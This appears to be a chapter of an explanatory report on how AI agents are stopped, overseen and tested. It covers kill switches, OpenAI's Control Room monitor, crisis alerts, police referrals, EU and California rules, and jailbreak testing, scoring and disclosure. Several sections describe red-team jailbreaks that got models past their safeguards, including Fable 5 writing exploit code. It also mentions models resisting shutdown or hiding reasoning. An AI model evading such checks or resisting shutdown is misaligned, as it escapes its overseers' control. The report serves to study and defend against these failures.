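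There is more than one way to pause or stop a system. *Control Channel*, part of the manual for the UK AI Security Institute's model-testing software, lists separate commands to cancel a task, pause it or "drain" it. Draining lets work in progress finish but starts nothing new. An ordinary pause also only prevents new work from starting, and the operator has to add a setting to freeze work already under way.

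### What a stop has to reach

An agent usually consists of several programs, and closing the chat window may stop only one of them.

| Part of the agent | What may continue | What the operator has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Model output | The next answer or tool call | Refuse further requests to the model |
| Running tools | A script that is already deleting files | End the script and anything it started |
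| Queued jobs | Emails scheduled for tomorrow | Remove them from the queue |
| Copies | Helper agents, or a program that restarts itself | Stop every copy and turn off automatic restarts |
| Credentials | Any program that holds the agent's keys | Cancel the keys and open logins |

Cancelling credentials first is often the quickest way to limit damage, but it can prevent a tool from finishing a step or cleaning up after itself.

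Suppose a wholesaler's AI agent has to pay 50 invoices of £2,000 each. For each invoice, it records "in progress", sends the bank transfer and then records "paid". A manager stops the agent just after the bank accepts the 23rd transfer. The ledger now shows 22 invoices paid (£44,000), one in progress and 27 untouched, but £46,000 has left the account. If someone restarts the job and the agent pays the in-progress invoice again, that supplier gets £4,000 instead of £2,000.

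Draining would have let the agent record the 23rd payment before it stopped. That is the better choice if the manager only wants to check something. If the manager has discovered that the account numbers are wrong, the agent should send no more transfers, but it should still record those it has sent. A builder therefore has to decide in advance where the agent can safely stop. The builder can also attach a unique reference to each payment, so that a bank that supports this recognises a repeat and does not pay twice.

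A record of completed steps makes recovery much easier. *See what's happening. Control what happens next* (2026), from Temporal, a company that sells software for running long jobs, describes an order for which the payment has succeeded but fulfilment has not started. Temporal's software keeps a history of what each job has completed and what it is waiting for, and lets staff pause the job and recover it. This history will not include anything the agent did through another program.

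Undoing an agent's actions is harder than stopping it. Many databases can group changes so that all of them take effect or none do, but a bank transfer to a stranger has no such protection, so the wholesaler can only ask for the money back. If the company restores last night's backup of its database at three in the afternoon, it also loses every genuine order placed since the backup was made. The agent must not have permission to delete the backups.

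### Control Room and Microsoft's draft code

OpenAI's *Control Room*, from November 2026, describes a central system that tracks all the company's research jobs that use a model, and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause its job.

凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how OpenAI's Control Room stops a job. A monitoring model reads the reasoning and actions of the model at work and, depending on the risk, raises an alert or pauses the job. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's ID to Control Room. The next time the job requests model output, the server checks whether it still has permission and refuses the request. The stop is delayed because the server uses a cache, a temporary store that saves it from looking up permissions each time. OpenAI is trying to make the stop immediate.

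The 35 seconds start when someone or something decides to intervene, which may be long after the trouble began. Suppose an agent is sending two wrong emails a second, a monitor takes one minute to notice, a person takes five minutes to decide, and the stop takes 35 seconds. The agent sends

2 × (60 + 300 + 35) = 790 emails.

An instant stop would prevent only 70 of them, while letting the monitor pause the job without waiting for the person would prevent 600. Refusing further model output would not by itself end a script the agent had already started.

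If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the server refuses all requests that depend on it until the service recovers. In research this mostly wastes computing time, but in a product that hospitals or shops rely on, every fault in the stop system would cause an outage. OpenAI's public models run on more centralised infrastructure with its own means of taking a model down, according to 凤凰网, so the 35-second figure does not apply to ChatGPT.

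Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct bars the company's in-house models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning, according to Bishop (2026), in *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*. The 37-page draft is meant to guide development from 2027, as Revell (2026) reports in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*. THE Journal, a trade publication, reported in September that Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training. The draft is therefore a statement of intent and gives no evidence about how Microsoft's current models respond when someone tries to stop them.

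Control Room's main advantage over a trained rule is that it works without the model's cooperation. A model that accepts shutdown would still be useful, because it would not try to keep a job going through a tool the operator had overlooked, and it could list the steps it had left unfinished. But operators cannot rely on a model accepting shutdown, just as designers cannot rely on trained refusals.

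### When a person takes over

A person who takes over needs to understand the situation and have time to act. Manheim and Homewood point out that some automated systems, such as those that control a car's fuel injection, run too fast for anyone to intervene. They also argue that watching a model change complex software in real time is not meaningful oversight, because even the software's developers often do not understand what a change will affect.

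Aviation partly addresses the problem of when to hand over to a person by specifying the altitudes, speeds and weather in which a crew may use automatic flight guidance. The builder of an agent can set similar limits, for example that a person takes over any payment above £5,000 or any task that has failed twice. The person then takes over at a known point, before the task has gone badly wrong.

A customer service chatbot might transfer a customer to an employee if the customer asks for a person, if the chatbot has failed to solve the problem, or if the customer raises a subject that the company reserves for staff, such as a bereavement. The employee should receive the conversation and a record of anything the chatbot has done or promised. Otherwise, the customer has to start again, and the employee may refuse a refund that the chatbot has already offered.

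How quickly a person answers depends on staffing. Suppose a company handles 10,000 chats a day and transfers 5% of them, and each takes an employee eight minutes. That is 67 hours of work, or about ten people on seven-hour shifts. If the chatbot transferred 10%, the company would need about 20. The company therefore has a financial reason to make the transfer option hard to find. A low transfer rate may mean either that the chatbot solves most problems or that customers give up.

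### Users at risk of suicide

There are too many conversations about suicide for most of them to be transferred to a person in this way. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is 1.2 million people a week. If a counsellor spent 20 minutes with each, OpenAI would need about 10,000 full-time counsellors.

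ChatGPT instead encourages these users to contact a crisis line or someone they trust. The message can appear at once and no employee has to read the conversation, but the user has to make contact themselves. In September 2025, OpenAI added alerts for parents whose accounts are linked to their teenager's. When an automatic system detects possible self-harm, trained staff review the case and decide whether to contact the parent.

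An outside test suggests that ChatGPT's alerts to parents often fail. Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026) describes a November test in which researchers from a nonprofit, the Center for Countering Digital Harm, posed as children. ChatGPT failed to send the promised parental alert in almost every case where a child appeared to be in crisis. The researchers judged 41% of its responses harmful, and 82% when they used simple ways around the safeguards. In one case, ChatGPT wrote a goodbye letter for a simulated 13-year-old.

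The researchers were deliberately testing the safeguards on subjects such as self-harm, so the 41% is not an estimate of how often ordinary children get harmful answers. The missing alerts are more worrying, because they are meant for children in crisis. Common Sense Media had found the same fault in several test conversations after the August launch of the teen version. On launch day, Torney and Radesky welcomed the expanded notifications in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, but asked for evidence that they work.

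The argument for human intervention is strongest when a provider's own systems have detected the danger. In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old boy who died by suicide sued OpenAI, alleging that its software had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm and that nobody intervened.

Alerts can also do harm. Some teenagers are in distress because of a parent, and telling that parent may put them in more danger. Others may stop confiding in the chatbot once they know a stranger might read the conversation and call home. A provider can count the alerts it sends but not the conversations that never take place, so its figures will tend to make alerts look better than they are.

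Tech Policy Press' *Teen Safety Is the Price of Admission for OpenAI and Its Peers* raises a broader concern, that people have used child safety before as a reason to weaken privacy protections. It accepts that safety and privacy sometimes conflict but questions whether protecting one must always weaken the other. Showing a crisis line, for example, barely reduces privacy, while an alert reduces it much more and so needs better evidence that it helps.

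### Threats and referrals to the police

Under the policy it published in April 2026, OpenAI may tell the police when a user seems to pose an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. The user need not have named a target, a method and a time. Automatic systems flag conversations, trained staff review them in context, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases.

OpenAI is also adding milder steps. According to Constantin, ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically if the user seems fixated on violence or on seriously harming another person. If this happens several times, OpenAI may temporarily pause the account. Since July, OpenAI has alerted parents with linked accounts when it deactivates their teenager's account over violence, and it is working on alerts for pauses. A pause requires less certainty than a police referral because OpenAI can reverse it,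 though someone who loses access may continue planning elsewhere.

OpenAI disclosed on 30 October that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. In the same post, it announced a Community Safety Report, which it plans to publish every six months from early 2027. Rijo (2026) notes in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that OpenAI did not say which countries received the referrals, how many led to arrests, how many users or conversations they came from, or how the total compared with earlier quarters. OpenAI has not committed to including any of this information in the report.

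OpenAI said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots and cited two news stories as support. One was about a Brazilian farmer who allegedly spent two months talking to ChatGPT about killing his young son and attacking the police. OpenAI passed information to the FBI, which sent it to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. Rijo reports that the man spent 54 days in custody and was released on 13 August with an electronic bracelet and a ban on approaching his son. He must therefore have been arrested around 20 June, before the quarter that the figure covers.

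The man denies guilt. His lawyer objects that OpenAI gave investigators his messages but not ChatGPT's replies. The replies could show whether he was describing a plan, writing fiction or answering the chatbot's questions. A provider that refers someone to the police should send the whole exchange, for the same reason that an exchange classifier checks both sides.

The case for referrals became much stronger after a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. OpenAI had closed the attacker's account the previous June over violent content but decided that the case did not meet its threshold for telling the police. Nobody can know whether a referral would have prevented the attack. Closing an account protects the provider's service but does not remove a threat to other people.

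Lowering the threshold will also send the police to more innocent people. Suppose 100 of 10 million users are planning violence. An automatic check flags 90 of them, along with 0.1% of everyone else, or about 10,000 people. If reviewers refer 81 of the 90 and clear 99% of the innocent people flagged, they refer about 100 innocent people. More than half of the referrals would be wrong, even though the reviewers were nearly always right. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI has published nothing that would allow a real calculation.

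Depending on where the user lives, a wrong referral might lead to a short conversation with an officer, weeks in custody or an armed raid. Therapists in California have had a duty since the 1970s to protect people whom a patient seriously threatens, but a therapist has met the patient and can ask another question before calling anyone. OpenAI's reviewers are judging a stranger from text. That is a reason to reserve referrals for specific and urgent threats, and to publish how many turn out to be mistaken.

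### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems, a category that includes software for filtering job applications, such as the hiring assistant. The provider has to design the system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it goes wrong
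- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse that output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

Article 26 requires the deployer, which for the hiring assistant is the employer, to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also suspend use and tell the provider if it has reason to think that using the system as instructed presents a serious enough risk.

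Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. Under an amendment that EU negotiators agreed in May 2026, it applies from 2 December 2027 to systems used for listed purposes such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

The "safe state" requirement is well chosen because it rules out a stop button that leaves the wholesaler's payments half recorded. But the Act does not define a safe state for each kind of system or set how fast a system must halt. It also does not specify how much time an overseer needs for each decision, or how often they must catch an error for the oversight to count as effective. Its rules are much more exact for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where at least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions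 for police and border control.

Manheim and Homewood note that the Act leaves standards bodies to define meaningful oversight, and that it assumes without evidence that oversight works. They cite the legal scholar Riikka Koulu's warning that a human in the loop could become an "empty procedural shell". An employer could appoint a trained overseer with a working stop button and still give that person 500 decisions a day to review, which would cause approval fatigue again.

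### California's companion chatbot law

California's SB 243 is narrower but more specific about crises. It applies to chatbots that can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations, and excludes those used only for customer service. Besides its rules for minors, it allows operators to run such a chatbot only if they have a protocol to keep it from producing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis line or similar service, and operators must publish details of the protocol online.

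From July 2027, operators must also tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many crisis referrals they issued in the previous calendar year. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

The law requires operators to use "evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal thoughts, but does not name any or set an acceptable miss rate. It does not require a person to review a conversation, contact a parent or call the police, and it sets no deadline for the referral. The annual count of referrals will also be hard to interpret, because an operator that shows a crisis line whenever someone mentions sadness will report more referrals than one that detects real danger accurately, and neither count will measure how many users called the line.

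## Testing the safeguards and repairing them after a failure

A provider can measure each safeguard separately and still not know how well they work together. One jailbreak may get past both the trained refusals and the classifier, and text from a new tool may bypass a classifier that did well in tests. The Frontier Model Forum notes that testing safeguards one at a time helps locate the weak one, while testing them in combination can reveal faults that appear only when they interact. Its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* advises developers to repeat the tests whenever they train the model further, change a safeguard, add a tool or build the model into a larger system.

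### What each kind of test can show

| Test | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out cases, kept out of training | Miss rate and false positive rate on known kinds of request | How the system handles a new kind of attack |
| Shadow deployment | Flag rate on real traffic | Miss rate, or how attackers would adapt to being blocked |
| Expert red team | Whether skilled people can get through, and at what cost | That nobody else could |
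| Bounty | Whether a wider range of people can get through | What people find and do not report |
| Government testers | Whether testers with access to secret intelligence can get through | Anything to outsiders, if the results stay secret |
| Live measures | Outages, sudden changes and complaints | Harmful requests that nobody noticed |

Held-out cases are useful only while they stay out of training data, so the testing company Gray Swan keeps its test items private. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* put the chance that a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons succeeds at 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon in November. If attempts were independent, 50 attempts would have a 51% chance of at least one success against Astra and a 95% chance against Neon. In practice, one attack may work nearly every time and another never, so a person who already knows an attack that works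 needs far fewer attempts.

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes an index that also scores whether models answer harmless requests, so that a model cannot do well by refusing everything. The index combines four public tests with a new one that checks whether models still refuse under common attack techniques.

Red teams can report how much an attack costs. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes tests by FAR.AI, an AI safety research non-profit, of how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each failed for less than $300, while those of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the tests. Five days later, Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, mentioned a universal jailbreak that had got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks, in *AI Jailbreak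 Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (2026). Safeguards that withstand a test by one team with a given budget may still fail against other attackers.

No amount of testing can show that a system has no jailbreaks. In June 2026 Apostol Vassilev of the US standards institute NIST proved that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every possible prompt, according to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* The proof does not establish how hard it is to find a working prompt, so the effort an attack takes is a more useful measure than whether one exists.

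Government testing adds limited public evidence about safeguards. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the White House finalised a voluntary framework in August for testing the hacking abilities of advanced American models. Such tests measure what a model can do, not whether its safeguards stop people from using those abilities. The government also decided not to publish the framework, according to *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), so customers cannot tell what a model had to do to pass.

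Measurements from live use mainly help detect faults in how the safeguards are installed. A sudden fall in the flag rate may mean that attackers have left or that the classifier has stopped running. An operator can tell which by sending a forbidden test request through the live system every hour and raising an alarm if the system answers it.

### The arithmetic of layers

Suppose two checks each miss 10% of attacks, and an attack succeeds only if both miss it. The chance of that is

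P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A missed).

For example, two checks, A and B, might each miss 10% of attacks. If their errors are independent, B misses 10% of the attacks that get past A, so together they miss 0.10 × 0.10 = 1% of all attacks. If they fail on exactly the same attacks, B catches none of the attacks that A misses, and together they still miss 10%.

The most direct way to estimate the overlap is to run both checks on the same known attacks. Neither check may block anything during the test, because B would then never see the attacks that A stopped. The results for 1,000 attacks might look like this (the numbers are invented):

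| | B catches | B misses | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A catches | 840 | 60 | 900 |
| A misses | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

The pair misses 4% of the attacks, four times as many as it would if A's and B's misses were independent. The operator can get the same figure with fewer runs of B by running it only on the 100 attacks that A missed. But in a test of 100 attacks instead of 1,000, the operator would expect one double miss if the misses were independent and four at this degree of overlap, and chance could easily hide the difference.

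In Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers, 110 dangerous commands got past both the person and the classifier, compared with about 100 expected if their errors had been independent.

Comparing what two checks catch in live traffic gives a rough estimate of the total number of harmful requests, which is otherwise unknown. Suppose check A correctly flags 90 harmful requests, check B correctly flags 80, and 72 of these are the same. B caught 80% of the requests that A caught. If B also caught 80% of all harmful requests, the total is 80 / 0.8 = 100. Together the checks found 98, so they both missed an estimated two. This method assumes that the checks make independent errors. If they tend to miss the same requests, the number that both missed is higher than the estimate.

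Any such estimate applies only to the attacks in the sample. A real attacker keeps the prompts that get past A and revises them to get past B too, so red teams need to attack the whole system as well as its parts.

Checks can also fail together because of something they share, such as the same training data or the same server. Suppose the two independent checks run on a server that lets everything through when it is overloaded, which happens 0.5% of the time. The miss rate becomes

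0.995 × 1% + 0.005 × 100% ≈ 1.5%.

Downtime of 0.5% has raised the miss rate by 50%. An operator can make checks less likely to fail together by combining different kinds, such as a classifier and a fixed limit on what an agent's account may do.

Extra layers tend to add false alarms. If each of two checks blocks 1% of harmless requests and either can block alone, together they block between 1% and 2%. The more their false alarms overlap, the fewer people they block, whereas overlap in the attacks they miss lets more attacks through.

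### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. In the month before, it had moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on its cyber safeguards. It had also told the government about the release several times and met no objection, according to a source close to Anthropic quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

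On Thursday, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told administration officials that its researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify several software flaws, and in one case it had written code showing how to exploit the flaw. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning. It is unclear whether Amazon ran the tests on its own initiative. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites an unnamed source who told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model.

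Accounts of what happened on Friday differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take down both Fable and Mythos because of a "national security threat", and provided no details.

At about 5:30 p.m. the White House sent Anthropic a letter placing both models under export controls. The order barred access by foreign nationals anywhere, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access. A guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised AI developers and their customers to consider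 whether they now needed controls based on users' nationality.

Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the report with the government and Amazon and trained a new classifier. The new version blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but caused more false alarms in coding. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extremely strong. The government lifted the controls on 30 June and Fable 5 returned the next day. Commerce secretary Howard Lutnick said that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" it, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

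The 99% figure applies to only one technique, and Anthropic published no figure for the additional false alarms. A fuller test of such a repair would use new variants of the attack that were not used in the retraining, and old attacks to check that the classifier had not become worse at catching them. It would also include ordinary requests from the people most likely to be affected, in this case programmers.

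### How serious the finding was

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued during the calls that the bypass was narrow. White House adviser David Sacks said the administration had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that he had refused. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" and that the order would never have happened if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

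The best evidence for Anthropic's view comes from its tests of other models. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could all find the same flaws. All eight models that Anthropic tried, including the small and much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of an exploit. Katie Moussouris, a security executive with whom Anthropic had shared Amazon's report, said the researchers had asked questions that ordinary defenders would ask. She considered the government's response far out of proportion.

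These tests make it unlikely that the specific answers in the report gave attackers much they could not get elsewhere. They are weaker evidence on whether the same technique could have extracted something worse. Anthropic states that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos-class models, but its account does not describe trying it on flaws that only those models can find. This mattered to the government. An official told Axios that the level of Mythos set these models apart from others on the market.

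Officials may also have had other reasons for concern. Semafor reported that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak, but it was unclear what evidence there was for this. Anthropic said the White House had not raised the matter in their conversations.

The order may have made future testing harder. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that it could discourage AI companies from being open with the government about their models. A company that expects a bad test result to lead to a shutdown within a day has less reason to share that result or to look for problems.

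### The proposed severity scale

The June dispute was partly about how to describe a jailbreak. In July Anthropic published a draft scale, Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), that scores a jailbreak on four axes. Anthropic is developing the scale with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Widely available tools can do the same | The output significantly speeds up even experts |
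| Breadth | The technique works on a single flaw | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | An attack takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding the technique takes months of specialist work | The technique is already public |

The scorer adds the four scores to get a provisional level: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The scorer may then raise the level but not lower it. Reasons to raise it include a single very dangerous output, a fault that will take a long time to fix, and a jailbreak that becomes worse when combined with another known one.

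If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad or easy it is. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell just before then would have scored highly because nothing else could find it. The same jailbreak with the same output would score zero today because every security scanner detects the flaw, so an attacker would gain nothing from it.

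This makes sense for deciding what to repair first, since a jailbreak that provides nothing new can wait. But scores go out of date, because a jailbreak can become less serious when a competitor releases a better model, even if nobody has repaired it. The people scoring it also have to agree on which tools count as widely available and which tasks to compare. Based on Anthropic's test results, the Amazon finding would score close to zero for capability gain. An official who thought the technique would also work on harder flaws would score it higher, but both sides would know that testing it on those flaws could settle the disagreement.

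Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, objects that the scale doesn't account for where the model is running. The same jailbreak is far more dangerous in an agent that controls live servers than in a customer service chatbot. Software security had the same problem with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates flaws from 0 to 10. Its scores don't reflect whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether the affected machine is exposed. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since stopped using CVSS scores to set repair deadlines for federal agencies.

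The newsletter also questions whether the companies whose models are being scored should own the scale. It suggests moving the work to an independent body such as OWASP, a software security organisation that is developing a broader scoring system for AI flaws. The newsletter's writer is a founding member of that project and so has an interest in the answer, but the AI companies do have a conflict of interest.

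The idea has since spread beyond Anthropic's partners. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that in November the Frontier Model Forum proposed a rating system, modelled on CVSS, that grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. A common scale would prevent each company from inventing its own, but the Forum's members are AI developers, so the proposal does not settle who should do the grading.

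### Getting a failure to someone who can fix it

A provider can fix a jailbreak only after learning about it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a specific route for reporting jailbreaks. Both required researchers reporting weapons-related jailbreaks to be accepted into a bounty programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement. The company then graded the finding against criteria the researcher could not see. A researcher who found that the same jailbreak worked on a competitor's model might not be free to warn the competitor.

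Keeping a jailbreak secret is well justified while it still works, because publishing it would let attackers use it, but secrecy is harder to justify after the repair. The secrecy rules for Anthropic's bounty covered jailbreaks even after they were fixed, so outsiders could not learn how many jailbreaks participants had found or how long the company took to fix them.

After the suspension, Anthropic opened a separate channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Anyone can report one without signing an agreement, publish it after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic, and tell other affected companies. Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports, so some researchers may be better off selling what they find.

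In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, then called xAI, about a universal jailbreak and included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. The only response was an automated reply.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearing house that would grade reports, notify every affected company at once and allow publication after a limited period. Software security has had such a body since 1988. AI developers already exchange some of this information privately. Frontier Model Forum members have shared security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks with one another, according to the forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. This helps members repair their own systems, but their customers don't learn from it how often the safeguards fail.

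### Models that users can download

Anthropic could repair Fable 5 for everyone at once because every request passes through servers that it or its cloud partners run. Users can run a downloadable model on their own hardware, where they can leave out the provider's classifiers, account checks and logs, and train away the model's refusals. If someone finds a serious fault after release, the developer can publish a safer version but cannot recall the copies people already have.

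A developer therefore has to do the most important test before release, assuming that the safeguards will be gone. OpenAI did this in 2025 for its downloadable model, gpt-oss. In *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, its researchers trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, then compared it with other models. The retrained model did worse than OpenAI o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already judged to be below its "High" capability level for biological risk. Such a test can miss dangers if outsiders later find better training methods or tools than the developer tried.

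Many downloadable models also behave less safely before anyone alters them. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that downloadable models did worst in a comparison of how leading models behave as autonomous agents.

How much this weakens the safeguards on closed models depends on how far behind the downloadable ones are. On 3 December 2026, Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the best of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on general benchmarks. In October the research group Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

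If the gap in cybersecurity ability between closed and downloadable models stays the same, a downloadable model should match the underlying abilities of June's Fable 5 by about December 2026 or January 2027. A jailbreak of that version would then give an attacker little that a downloadable model could not, and the jailbreak's score for capability gain would fall towards zero. Safeguards on closed models would still matter for newer abilities that no downloadable model has yet, so a provider with limited staff should test and repair the safeguards on those abilities first.
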